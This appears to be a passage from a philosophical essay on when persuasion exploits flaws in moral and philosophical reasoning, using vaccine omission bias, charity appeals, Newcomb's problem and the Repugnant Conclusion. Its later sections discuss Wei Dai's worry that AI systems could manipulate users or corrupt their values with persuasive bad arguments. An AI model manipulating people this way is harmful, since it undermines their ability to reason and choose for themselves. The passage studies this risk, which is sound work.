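| So bad that nothing outweighs it | 0 | No |

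A parent whose limit was the students' average of 5.5 would treat a death she causes as about 1.8 times as bad as one she doesn't cause, so she would barely accept this vaccine.

Suppose a campaigner against vaccination sends parents a leaflet that says "If the vaccine kills your child, your act will have caused her death." The statement is true, and it puts parents off vaccination, as he expected. Whether he has exploited a flaw in their reasoning depends on whether the leaflet would have moved a better reasoner. If a death one causes is exactly as bad as a death one allows, it would not have, and he has exploited omission bias. If a death one causes is three times as bad, he has reminded parents of a fact that ought to decide the matter. The answer therefore depends on the moral theory, since the parents, the words and the psychological mechanism are the same in both cases.

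Ritov and Baron argue that the reluctance is a bias. They accept that the distinction between acts and omissions is usually sensible, because people who cause harm tend to know more about what they are doing, and to have worse intentions, than people who let it happen. But they think people overgeneralise it to cases where knowledge and intention are the same. Suppose you must either kill 5 people or let 10 die, and chance will pick the victims from the same population. Everyone in that population is twice as likely to die if you do nothing, so everyone would prefer you to act. If someone objects that killing still seems worse, Ritov and Baron answer that the dispute is about whether this intuition is correct.

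That answer seems too quick, since their own argument relies on the intuition that it is wrong to go against what everyone prefers. The argument is still good, and people who think killing is worse than letting die can accept much of it. Most of them would forbid a surgeon to kill one patient to save two others, but would let her perform a dangerous operation on a patient who would be in more danger without it. Vaccinating one's own child is more like the operation, so the mother's refusal is harder to defend than the slogan "causing death is worse than allowing it" suggests. Someone who sincerely accepts the last row of the table will not agree.

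A different leaflet might exploit something that both theories count as a flaw. Ritov and Baron told the students that only 100 in 10,000 children were susceptible to the side effects and that no test could identify them. This did not change the overall risk, but the highest death rate the students would accept fell from 5.5 to 4.4. It fell to 3.2 when they also read that the susceptible children had too much of a certain chemical in their bodies. Knowing about the chemical would not change how the mother might cause her daughter's death or how likely she was to do so. A campaigner who mentioned it only to frighten her would be relying on a response that hardly any moral theory supports.

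### Donations to one child

The charity that shows donors one named child hopes to benefit from the *identifiable-victim effect*, the tendency to give more to a particular person than to people known only from statistics. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested the effect on 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania. Each participant earned five one-dollar bills for completing an unrelated survey, then read a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters had a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and promised that the money would go to her. Others gave statistics, for example that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children. Before reading the letter, half the participants read a short lesson on the effect.

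| Average donation | Letter about Rokia | Letter with statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Without the lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| After the lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson halved donations to Rokia without significantly increasing donations in response to the statistics. In another experiment, donations to Rokia averaged $2.38 when her story appeared alone and $1.43 when the letter also contained the statistics. In a third, people who had just done arithmetic gave less to Rokia than people who had just described their feelings, but the two groups gave similar amounts in response to the statistics.

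Small and colleagues say there is no correct amount to give, so in their view the bias is only that people care inconsistently, not that they give too much to Rokia or too little to the millions. But inconsistency alone doesn't show which level of giving was the mistake, and the coffee mug raised the same difficulty. If $1.17 was the right donation, Rokia's picture exploited a flaw. If $2.83 was right, the picture helped donors give what they should, and the flaw was in how the other group responded to the statistics. If people who have just been handed $5 ought to give all of it to the hungry, both groups gave too little, and the picture brought donors closer to the right amount.

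The lesson raises the same question. A person who wanted the charity to fail could send it to donors, and everything in it would be true. If $2.83 was the right amount to give, the lesson made people respond worse to Rokia's hunger, even though encouraging people to think about their reactions sounds like the opposite of manipulation. Small and colleagues are uneasy about this result. They suggest that spending large sums on one victim is inefficient, but that people might give less overall without appeals that focus on one victim.

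Even the charge of inconsistency needs a moral premise. Each participant in the experiment read only one letter, so nobody gave different amounts to the two causes. Someone might also think that a dollar makes a real difference to one girl but no noticeable difference to three million children. A critic can answer that a dollar buys as much food in either case, but this assumes that what matters is the amount of food, not the share of the problem it solves. Later attempts to replicate the identifiable-victim effect have had mixed results, and some large studies found almost no effect, so charities may gain less from photographs than they expect.

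### Moral heuristics

*Moral heuristics* (Sunstein, 2005) argues that people use shortcuts in moral thinking, as they do in thinking about facts, and that these generally work well but sometimes produce mistaken and even absurd judgements. One of its examples is the distinction between acts and omissions. "Do not do what might kill someone" could be such a shortcut. It keeps people from doing a great deal of harm, but it might lead to a mistaken judgement when a parent considers a vaccine.

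We can usually show people when a shortcut has misled them on a factual question. Many people who get the Linda question wrong, for example, are embarrassed when they see why. Sunstein concedes that comparable moral cases, in which an error is both tempting and uncontroversial on reflection, are hard to find. He still warns against treating moral intuitions as fixed points in reflective equilibrium, the method of bringing our judgements at different levels of generality into line with one another.

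Sunstein's critics asked what justified calling the judgements errors. Mikhail (2005), in *Moral heuristics or moral competence?*, objected that Sunstein had a theory of performance errors but no theory of moral competence. Similarly, a linguist can't identify a slip of the tongue without knowing something about the grammar of the speaker's language. Casebeer (2005) thought Sunstein needed a stronger background moral theory than the "weak consequentialism" he relied on.

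According to *Cognitivism, controversy, and moral heuristics* (2005), people who reject act consequentialism, the view that the right act is whichever has the best consequences, may deny that Sunstein's examples involve mistakes. The commentary then defends Sunstein on the ground that the judgements are mistaken within a theory that gives consequences moral weight. This defence does not work for every such theory. A mother who thinks a death she causes is three times as bad as one she allows still gives weight to consequences, since she would accept a vaccine that killed 3 in 10,000, but she can refuse one that killed 5 without violating her theory.

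Sunstein (2005), in *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics*, replied that we can identify moral errors without endorsing any contentious moral view. That is plausible for the students who became more cautious when they read about an undetectable risk group, but much less plausible for a refusal based on the difference between causing and allowing death.

*Cognitive heuristics and deontological rules* (2005) distinguishes mental shortcuts from deontological rules, which forbid or require certain acts for reasons other than their results. A rule may begin as an automatic emotional reaction, but people maintain it deliberately. Suppose one mother has considered the figures and still believes she must never risk killing her child, while another flinches at the word "caused". The campaigner's leaflet reminds the first of her principles but triggers an unconsidered reaction in the second. If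 we judge people by their own considered commitments, he exploits a flaw only in the second mother. A critic who thinks the rule itself is a mistake will say that he exploits a flaw in both, and that the first has merely learned to defend her error.

Singer (2005), in *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism*, defends utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever produces the most well-being, against the frequent objection that it conflicts with common moral intuitions. He thinks that understanding the role of moral heuristics undermines this objection. But a heuristic can also give the right answer. The objection loses its force only if the heuristic behind the intuition misfires in the cases where the intuition and utilitarianism conflict, and a critic of utilitarianism will deny that it does.

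### Can psychology show which judgements are errors?

The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene has tried to make progress by studying how people make moral judgements. Much of his work concerns a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Most people think it is permissible to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, but wrong to stop it by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Greene's explanation is that the thought of pushing someone triggers an automatic emotional response, while approval of sacrificing one person for five usually comes from slower, controlled reasoning.

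Greene (2003) agrees with traditional philosophers that what is the case is sharply distinct from what ought to be, but thinks science can prompt us to re-evaluate our moral values. *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (Greene 2014) argues that a deeper understanding of moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism. The title compares automatic responses to a camera's automatic settings, which work well in familiar conditions and badly in unusual ones. If Greene is right, psychologists might be able to show that reluctance to cause death is a bias without first settling the dispute between moral theories.

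Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, argues that this kind of argument faces a dilemma. It may rely on the fact that certain intuitions are emotional or products of evolution, but this does not show that they are unreliable, since fear of snakes is also emotional and evolved, and it is often justified. Or it may rely on the claim that the intuitions respond to something morally irrelevant, such as whether the killer uses his own hands. But that is a moral claim, and Berker thinks the conclusion depends entirely on it and not on the findings about the brain.

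Even if Berker is right that Greene needs a moral premise, the psychology can still be useful, because people don't always know what they are responding to. Someone may be surprised to learn from an experiment that she objects more to pushing a man than to dropping him through a trapdoor by remote control, and she may agree that the difference should not matter. The experiment and her own moral view together then show that her judgment has gone wrong. This method works only if she accepts the moral premise. Almost nobody thinks that pushing the man is worse merely because it involves touching him, but many people think, after long reflection, that causing a death is worse than allowing one. An experiment showing that parents respond to the difference between causing and allowing a death would not give them a reason to stop.

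Evolution might seem to supply a reason. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) give the example of someone who discovers that she believes baobab trees are native to Australia because a pill made her believe it. The belief could still be true, but she has lost her justification for it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection is like the pill because it shaped our values without regard to moral truth. Dale and Saad cite Greene's case against deontological values as one example of a *local* debunking argument, which is meant to discredit some values but not others.

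An argument that uses evolution to discredit only some of our values has to explain why it doesn't discredit the others too. If evolution made us reluctant to kill, it presumably also made us care whether our children live, and the case for vaccination depends on our caring about that. Some philosophers, including Peter Singer, answer that evolution would not have produced concern for everyone's good, so that concern must have a better source. But this answer doesn't cover a parent's wish to save her own child, which is not impartial. Defenders of deontological rules may also reply that they, too, reached their views by reasoning.

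### Consistency as a partial standard

People who disagree about morality may still agree that a person should not change her verdict because the wording changed. In the disease problem, students chose differently depending on whether they read about lives saved or deaths. If both versions describe the same options, at least one of the two common answers must be wrong. We can conclude this without a theory of what to do about epidemics, but it doesn't settle whether the students should have taken the certain option or the gamble.

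The philosopher Tamara Horowitz argued in 1998 that framing might also explain the intuition that harming is worse than failing to help. In one of two cases she took from Warren Quinn, a rescuer can save either five people or one person elsewhere, and most people think he may save the five. In the other, he can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road, and most people think he must not. Horowitz suggested that we see the death of the person on the road as a loss, because he is safe unless the rescuer comes, but see saving the person elsewhere as a forgone gain. Kahneman and Tversky had found that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The intuition might therefore come from the starting point we use to judge gains and losses, and have nothing to do with morality.

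Frances Kamm replied that the difference between losses and missed gains is not the same as the difference between harming and not helping. Suppose you could put out a fire in your neighbour's house but don't. He loses his house, just as another neighbour would if you burned hers down, but burning down a house still seems much worse than letting one burn. Horowitz's explanation doesn't account for this difference, so it can't fully explain the intuition.

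Kamm's reply also shows a limit on what appeals to consistency can prove. To call someone inconsistent for judging two cases differently, we have to claim that the cases are alike in every way that matters. "Saving 200 of 600" and "letting 400 of 600 die" are plausibly two descriptions of one outcome, but "causing 5 deaths" and "allowing 10" describe different acts, and consequentialists and their opponents disagree about whether that difference matters. A consequentialist who calls the mother inconsistent for accepting more deaths from vaccine failure than from side effects has already assumed that only the number of deaths matters.

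Where everyone agrees that a difference is irrelevant, consistency seems to be a useful test for manipulation. If a person's verdict changes with the wording and an influencer chooses his wording for that reason, he is taking advantage of an unstable judgement. But we may not know whether he is exploiting a flaw. His wording might have helped her see the matter clearly, and her mistake might lie in how she would have responded to the other wording. Rokia's picture could have helped donors in this way if they would otherwise have ignored three million hungry children. Training in ethics doesn't obviously solve the problem, since even professional philosophers' verdicts can depend on the order in which they consider cases.

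### The reversal test

In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for *status quo bias*, an unjustified preference for the way things are. The test is meant to detect this bias without a complete moral theory. It applies to judgements about the consequences of changing some quantity, and their main example was human intelligence.

1. Someone judges that increasing the quantity would have bad consequences overall.
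2. We ask her whether decreasing it would also have bad consequences overall.
3. If she says yes, we ask why the present level should be better than the levels on either side of it.
4. If she has no good answer, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

The test rests on the idea that there are many possible levels, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the current one were the best. Someone who opposes change in either direction can respond by explaining why it is not a coincidence. For example, a driver who opposes both raising and lowering the speed limit on a road may know that engineers chose it after studying the accidents there. Bostrom and Ord consider more general explanations, including that evolution has already adapted us to our circumstances, that change is costly, and that it carries unknown risks.

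To deal with some of these, they add a *double reversal test*. Suppose a chemical in the water supply is about to damage everyone's brain slightly, and a safe treatment would raise intelligence just enough to make up for it. Most people would take the treatment. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than before. If it seems absurd to put more of the chemical in the water to stay as we are, we apparently think higher intelligence would be good after all, and our original opposition to increasing it looks like a preference for the status quo.

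The test can expose a weak argument without specifying the ideal level of intelligence. A politician who opposed every change to a policy on the grounds that people are comfortable with what they know would have something to explain, whatever his moral theory. But failing to explain a preference does not prove bias, because someone may have a sound sense that a system is delicately balanced without being able to say why. The philosopher Jacob Nebel argued in 2015 that favouring the status quo can be fully rational, for example if we have a reason to preserve valuable things that already exist which does not apply to merely possible replacements. On that view, a preference the test detects may need no correction.

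The test is also unsuited to deciding whether omission bias is a bias, because Bostrom and Ord designed it for judgements about consequences. In the double reversal, we refuse to poison the water, and in the original case we refuse to enhance ourselves. Someone who thinks that interfering with people is worse than letting things happen can refuse both without contradicting herself. Ritov and Baron mention experiments in which they separated the preference for not acting from the preference for the status quo, by asking people about cases where keeping things as they were required an action. They found that people's responses depended on whether they had to act rather than on whether the status quo survived.

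### Guilt

Suppose the mother refuses the vaccine. Her sister tells her she is gambling with her daughter's life and should be ashamed, and the mother feels so guilty that she books an appointment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if what they prefer to do is seriously immoral. So if refusing the vaccine is seriously wrong, the sister may only have made the mother feel guilt she should already have felt. But if a parent may reasonably refuse to risk causing her child's death, the guilt is unwarranted and, by an objective standard, the sister has exploited it.

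The campaigner's leaflet uses guilt in the opposite direction, getting parents to imagine how they would feel if the vaccine killed their child. *When taking action means accepting responsibility* reports that parents with a stronger omission bias gave vaccination a lower priority, and links their reluctance to the blame they expected to deserve if side effects harmed their child. Ritov and Baron argue that it is selfish for parents to refuse a vaccine to spare themselves regret, because the child bears the risk.

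That criticism is fair if the parent is only protecting her own feelings. But she may take the guilt she expects as a sign that vaccinating would be wrong. This would be a poor inference even if causing death is worse than allowing it. A careful driver who kills a child who runs into the road will feel terrible even though he did nothing wrong, and we might think less of him if he didn't. A leaflet that led parents to treat expected guilt as proof of wrongdoing would therefore exploit a mistake that people on both sides of the dispute could recognise. Whether this leaflet does so depends on what its readers infer.

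### What a moral reasoning error could be

Some disagreement about moral error comes from *metaethics*, the study of what moral claims mean, whether any are true, and how we could know them. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels. A realist can say that a reasoning error is a way of thinking that tends to lead people away from those truths. On this view a whole society can share an error, and the mother might be making one even if she, her neighbours and all their ancestors approved of her reasoning. But it is hard to find out whether she is. Dale and Saad describe *global* debunking arguments, which use evolution to challenge all our moral values at once. A realist who could not answer these arguments would have no way to identify moral errors, despite knowing what they are.

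Moral relativists think that moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of a person or a society. On this view, an error is a departure from the relevant standards, so the campaigner might exploit a bias by sending his leaflet to a community that cares only about outcomes, but give a reason by sending it to one that condemns causing death above all. Relativism makes errors easier to find, because we can learn a community's standards by studying it. It also brings back the question of whose standards count, since the campaigner, the mother and her doctor may belong to different communities.

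Constructivism falls between these views. Sharon Street, whom Dale and Saad discuss, responds to evolutionary arguments by holding that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would produce from people's actual moral attitudes. On her view, an error is a failure to follow the procedure correctly. To apply this to the mother, we would need to know which procedure to use, and working that out is as hard as choosing the idealised conditions under which a person's verdict counts.

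Expressivists think that moral judgements mainly express attitudes, such as disapproval, and do not describe moral facts. Most of them still want to speak of moral errors. They can call the mother's reasoning mistaken if they disapprove of forming attitudes in that way, for instance by letting a vivid word outweigh a child's safety. They can also criticise her for holding attitudes that conflict with each other, though they have found it difficult to explain what makes two attitudes inconsistent. On their view, someone who says that the leaflet exploits a bias is partly expressing a moral attitude towards the reasoning it relies on, and so cannot present the claim as a neutral finding of psychology.

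None of these positions determines whether causing death is worse than allowing it. Realists disagree with one another about this, and so do expressivists. Two people could agree about what a moral error is and still disagree about whether the mother made one when she refused the vaccine after reading the leaflet.

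## Why philosophical arguments are the hardest case

The mother who refused the vaccine and the sister who shamed her could at least agree on how many children the disease and the vaccine kill. Philosophical disputes often lack even that common ground. Suppose a friend convinces a student that past and future events are as real as present ones. Nothing that happens later will show whether the student is right. Anyone who wants to know whether the friend exploited a flaw in the student's reasoning therefore has to judge the reasoning itself, because the conclusion can't be checked.

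In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog counts the nature of time and the existence of God among the questions whose answers we can't verify. He doesn't conclude that we know nothing about these questions. We presumably know that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with false signs of age, though no observation could rule out that it did. But this example is easy because hardly anyone disagrees about it.

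Philosophers also lack an agreed method. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, by the computer engineer Wei Dai, describes philosophy as what people do with confusing questions that they have no established method for answering. Mathematicians can settle a debate by producing a proof, but perhaps no number of rounds of argument would settle every philosophical question. Dai compares philosophy to a kind of computer, described by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can revise its answers. It solves a problem if it eventually settles on the right answer, but an observer never knows whether the current answer is the final one. Similarly, the student has changed his mind but cannot tell whether he has made progress.

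### Newcomb's problem

People who disagree about values can often agree on how someone should choose, given what that person wants and believes. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969, people disagree about that too. Tom can take only a closed box, or both the closed box and an open one containing £1,000. Yesterday, someone who predicts such choices correctly 99% of the time put £1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that Tom would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that he would take both.

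One camp says that Tom should treat his choice as evidence of what she predicted. His average winnings are then

one box: 0.99 × £1,000,000 = £990,000

both boxes: 0.99 × £1,000 + 0.01 × £1,001,000 = £11,000.

The other camp says that he should consider only what his choice can cause. It can't change what she did yesterday. If *q* is the probability that the million is already in the box, his average winnings are

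one box: *q* × £1,000,000

both boxes: *q* × £1,000,000 + £1,000.

Taking both boxes is better by £1,000 whatever *q* is. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 39% accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes, and 31% accepted or leaned towards taking one. In the 2009 survey, the figures were 31% and 21%. Most of the others were undecided or didn't know the problem well enough to answer.

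Watching people play would not settle the matter, because people who agree about every payment still disagree about what the payments show. If 100 people took one box and 100 took both, the first group would receive about £99 million in total and the second about £1.1 million. Those who favour one box think this shows that the first group reasoned better. Their opponents reply that the predictor has chosen to reward bad reasoning, and that everyone who took one box would have had £1,000 more by taking both.

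Suppose a friend tells Tom, "The money is already there or it isn't, so leaving £1,000 behind can't help you." Another tells him, "Nearly everyone who takes one box goes home a millionaire." Both statements are true. People who favour taking one box would say the first friend exploits Tom's tendency to ignore what his choice reveals, while people who favour taking two would say the second exploits his tendency to confuse a sign of wealth with a cause of it. Expected utility theory, the standard Hanson and Kysar used for consumers, can't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about which probabilities belong in the calculation.

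### A valid argument for a repugnant conclusion

Philosophers agree about most of logic, so one might hope that nobody could be manipulated with a logically valid argument, whose conclusion must be true if its premises are. An argument in population ethics that Derek Parfit made famous provides a test. One version of it has three premises.

1. A population gets better if everyone in it becomes happier and extra people come into existence whose lives are worth living.
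2. Of two populations of the same size, the one with more total well-being, shared equally, is better.
3. If B is better than A, and C is better than B, then C is better than A.

Suppose 100 people each have a well-being of 100, where anything above 0 makes a life worth living. By the first premise, raising them to 101 and adding 100 people at 1 is an improvement. The average is now 51, so by the second premise it would be better still for all 200 to be at 52. Repeating the two steps gives 400 people at 28, then 800 at 16, then 1,600 at 10. By the third premise, those 1,600 people are a better population than the original 100. With smaller increases and newcomers who are less happy, the same steps can bring well-being as close to 0 as one likes. So for any population of very happy people, there is a better one consisting of a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit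 called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

Suppose a lobbyist who wants larger families shows the argument to Nora, a legislator who is 90% sure of each of its three premises. The chance that at least one premise is false is at most 30%, so she ought to be at least 70% sure of the conclusion. But she is 95% sure that the conclusion is false. To become consistent, she could raise her confidence in the conclusion from 5% to 70%, or keep it at 5% and lower her confidence in each premise to about 68%. She can't choose between these options using only logic and probability theory.

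If Nora rejects the conclusion, the lobbyist may say that she is clinging to an intuition. People are bad at imagining large numbers, so she may feel that the huge population is worse only because she fails to grasp how many lives it contains. If she accepts the conclusion, a critic may say that clever words misled her, since each step seemed harmless but together they led her to something she had excellent reason to disbelieve. Both weaknesses are real, and deciding which is at work requires a view about how much an intuition about a conclusion should count against the premises that lead to it. Philosophers disagree about this. In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists published a joint statement that a theory of population ethics could be adequate even if it implied the Repugnant Conclusion. Others still consider the conclusion a good reason to reject any theory that implies it.

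### Can we defer to the experts?

Perhaps trained philosophers can reliably recognize a good argument even if they can't state a method. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested part of this idea in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They gave online questionnaires to 324 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 753 with graduate degrees in other subjects and 1,389 without graduate degrees. Participants judged pairs of imaginary cases, including versions of the trolley problem, and the researchers varied which case came first. People tend to judge diverting the trolley more harshly if they have just considered pushing a man off a footbridge.

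The order of the questions affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. It also affected what they said afterwards about general principles, such as the doctrine of double effect, which says that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. A philosopher might think she had derived her judgements from the principle when the order had influenced both.

A second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), added a version of the disease problem and made some participants wait and consider other ways of describing the case. This did not reduce the effects. They were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these issues or had already held a stable opinion about them.

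These results count against using an individual philosopher's reaction to a case as the standard, because an influencer who chose the order of the cases could sway her about as easily as anyone else. They are weaker evidence about philosophers' ability to find a gap in an argument, which the experiments did not measure, or about what a profession can learn from years of mutual criticism. They also don't show which order leads to the better judgement. Thinking about the footbridge first might distort someone's view of the diversion, or it might make her notice that a man dies in both cases. We could sensibly defer to philosophers where criticism has led most of them to the same answer, but not where they are split 39% to 31%.

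### Dai's argument

Dai (2019) thinks this matters a great deal once AI systems can argue better than people. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, he worries about AI corrupting people's values, both intentionally and unintentionally. Someone might ask a system to win people over to a cause, or a system might ask its user so many leading questions that the user's answers change. One can reconstruct his argument about protecting people as follows.

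1. An argument can persuade people without being good.
2. AI systems will be able to produce such arguments in large numbers.
3. Whoever protects people from them has to stop the bad arguments without also stopping the good ones, so the protector must be able to tell them apart.
4. In philosophy the protector cannot do this by checking conclusions, so it has to judge the reasoning.
5. Judging the reasoning requires an account of what makes philosophical reasoning correct.

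Such an account would belong to *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning correct. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* uses "solving metaphilosophy" to mean understanding philosophical reasoning as well as we understand mathematical reasoning. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai writes that defending against AI-powered persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, and that this may take at least several decades, judging by the history of metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics.

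The third step is why the protector can't simply stop all persuasion. If Nora's AI adviser hid every argument that might change her mind about population, it would protect her from the lobbyist's tricks but also prevent her from discovering that she was wrong.

Dai has proposed two technical approaches. The first is to solve metaphilosophy well enough for an AI to distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones. The second is a "hybrid approach", in which an AI takes its goals from idealised humans, so it can repair the damage if someone has corrupted its user. He also favours pausing AI development to gain time. A critic answered that a pause would do far more good, plausibly ten times as much, once AI was capable enough to help with the problem. Dai replied that there could be more than one pause, and that later ones would be much easier if the first lasted until people could build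 aligned AIs that were also competent at philosophy and strategy.

The research organisation Forethought published an interview with Dai in 2026. He and Fin Moorhouse discussed whether we must solve metaphilosophy before trusting AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether the most advanced systems will inevitably be worse at philosophy than at coding, mathematics and science. They also discussed whether a good future requires people to converge in philosophy or well-designed institutions would be enough. If institutions are enough, the fifth step matters less, because a court, for example, can give both parties a fair hearing without a theory of which arguments ought to persuade it.

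### Counsel and manipulation

Dai hopes there is a correct account to find. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts there is one for manipulation. He argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that the everyday distinction between counsel and manipulation rests on a mistaken picture of free will. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and she presses it, we feel that the act really came from Bob. We trace it back to his will and stop there, as if his will had no causes of its own. But everyone's desires have causes, including upbringing, hunger and what other people have told them. The better an observer can predict a person, the less sense it makes to ask whether her choice came from her or from whatever influenced her.

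Byrnes adds that we tend to say "counsel" when we like an influence and "manipulation" when we don't. He points out that Dale Carnegie titled his book *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, rather than something about manipulating people into liking you. An AI that wanted to avoid manipulation might likewise keep steering people and think of it as helpful advice.

Byrnes also finds problems with the definitions that AI researchers have suggested. One compares what a person wants after talking to an AI with what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing, but plain facts change what people want too. Another requires the AI not to care what she ends up believing. Byrnes thinks this fits our intuitions well, but a good teacher does care whether a pupil understands, and plans her explanations accordingly. He thinks it is worth asking whether the AI moves a person towards what she would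 conclude after ideal reflection, though he has several doubts, including whether such reflection has a definite result and whether she would stay sane.

Armstrong reached a similar conclusion by comparing the techniques of explainers and manipulators. Byrnes's appeal to free will seems less convincing as a general argument. The mathematics teacher who wrote a counterexample on the board predicted exactly how her pupil would respond and caused him to change his mind, yet nobody would say she manipulated him. A belief can have causes and still be a good response to a proof. So we can distinguish counsel from manipulation without believing in uncaused choices, if we have a standard for good responses. However, Byrnes is mainly concerned with desires, and there is no equivalent of a counterexample for deciding what to want.

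One commenter suggested a reason to think a principled distinction exists. A general problem-solver divides its goals into smaller ones, and the parts working on these must not take over one another's resources or rewrite one another's aims. Any powerful intelligence would therefore have to discover some form of non-manipulation among its own parts. Byrnes doubts that minds contain such separate parts. He thinks a person drying a sweater for a party avoids shrinking it just by keeping the party in mind. Even if the commenter is right, the parts of one mind share a goal by which to judge interference, but Nora and the lobbyist do not.

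### Using a standard without a theory of it

Even if Dai is right that protecting people requires a standard of philosophical reasoning, it doesn't follow that anyone must solve metaphilosophy first, because people can follow a standard without having a theory of it. A speaker of standard English can tell that "she have went" is wrong, though she may be unable to state the rule and almost certainly can't explain why English has it. Mathematicians proved theorems for more than two thousand years before anyone developed modern logic. Philosophers, too, often agree that an argument is bad before they agree on why.

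Shmi, a commenter on Dai's argument, gave an example from physics. Calculations suggested that certain theories of fundamental forces had an unavoidable flaw, and Soviet physicists rejected the approach for years. Others carried on, and their theory of electricity and magnetism became the most precise in physics, although Shmi says it is still mathematically inconsistent. Shmi suspects that AI researchers could make similarly adequate progress without resolving every philosophical difficulty. The comparison helps answer whether foundations must come first, but the physicists could tell they were succeeding because their predictions matched experiments.

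Grammar also differs from philosophy in two ways. First, fluent speakers agree about most sentences, and their agreement largely determines what is grammatical. People disagree about Newcomb's problem, and even if everyone took both boxes, they might all be wrong. Second, a persuasive AI might search through millions of arguments for bad ones that people accept, whereas nobody is searching for ungrammatical sentences that sound correct.

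*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* explains why this is a problem for an AI trained to judge arguments by imitating philosophers. Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and gradually changing how one does both in response to past arguments. Developers might train an AI to imitate the evaluation, then have a computer search for the arguments that score best. This would leave out the other two parts, which are harder to learn because there are few examples of new ideas and the gradual changes aren't visible. A philosopher who keeps meeting a persuasive kind of bad argument may learn to distrust it, but a fixed imitation of her current judgement would keep rating it highly.

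This is a good reason not to rely on imitation alone, but a partial standard might still stop a lot of manipulation. The table below lists some ways of influencing a person's philosophical views and what we would have to assume to say that each exploits a flaw.

| Influence | What we must assume |
|---|---|
| Using "free" to mean "uncaused" in one premise and "not coerced" in the next | A word should keep its meaning throughout an argument |
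| Telling Tom that nearly all philosophers take both boxes | He wants a true report of their opinions |
| Showing someone the footbridge before the diversion, to get a harsher verdict | The order of the cases should make no difference |
| Telling Tom that his choice can't change what is in the box | He should treat his choice as evidence |
| Telling Nora to trust her revulsion at the huge population | Her intuition should not outweigh the premises |

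Most philosophers would accept the first two assumptions, and many would accept the third. An AI that flagged ambiguous words, corrected false reports and presented cases in more than one order would therefore partly protect Tom and Nora without taking a side on boxes or populations. It could not tell either of them whether to accept the best arguments on each side. Whether that is enough depends partly on how much we want to achieve. Another commenter, William_S, distinguished a pretty good future from the best possible one, and thought Dai's argument showed that we risk losing a lot of value, not that a pretty good future was out of reach. Dai accepts a significant chance that we will get lucky, but thinks it unwise to rely on this.

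### Borrowing methods from questions we can check

A standard for philosophy might also come from subjects where answers can be checked. Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan by Carl Shulman to do this. Developers would train several highly capable AIs to reason in different ways; some might give more weight to intuitions and others to simplicity. The developers would test the AIs on checkable questions, such as problems in mathematics and forecasting, and then put philosophical questions to whichever did best.

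A good record on checkable questions is some evidence of good reasoning, and better evidence than anyone's confidence in their own philosophical judgement. But two AIs could do equally well on every checkable question and still disagree about Nora's argument, because one gave more weight to intuitions about value, which forecasting never tests. Further testing would not distinguish the two AIs, just as watching Ruth in more situations could not distinguish the rational Ruth from the anti-rational one. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the right ways of reasoning may differ between checkable and philosophical questions, and that good methods may not help an AI with the wrong starting intuitions. He thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that people could, at least in principle, build an AI able to answer important moral questions correctly.

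He also suggests having philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning rather than on their conclusions. The best of those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on our often being able to recognise better philosophy than we can produce. For example, someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem can admire a brilliant defence of taking one. However, the ideal Kantian might score as well as the ideal utilitarian, and then the grades would not show which was right. Any weakness that all the graders shared would also pass from one generation to the next. In another Forethought podcast, Moorhouse was sceptical that such repeated self-evaluation would work well enough, and the discussion covered whether we could tell that an AI was better at philosophy than any human.

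A critic in the comments on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, a later post by Dai, went further and said that good philosophy always needs contact with reality. The critic argued that humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning, and expected to learn more about philosophy from building a company than from thinking alone. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify. That is a fair question, because running a company would not tell Nora how to compare populations. But it might make her more suspicious of long arguments in general, which would help when she next met the lobbyist.

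The same critic thought there might be no correct metaphilosophy, just as there are no "right preferences". Dai considers this possible and wishes more people would study the question. If there is no correct metaphilosophy, the bias-exploitation definition gives no single answer on whether the arguments that divide Tom's two friends are manipulative, and an AI designed to block manipulation would have to use a standard that someone chose.

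### Reflective equilibrium

Many philosophers would say that we never needed a separate standard of good reasoning. Nelson Goodman argued in the 1950s that we justify rules of inference and particular inferences by bringing them into agreement with each other. We change a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. John Rawls applied the same idea to ethics and called the result *reflective equilibrium*.

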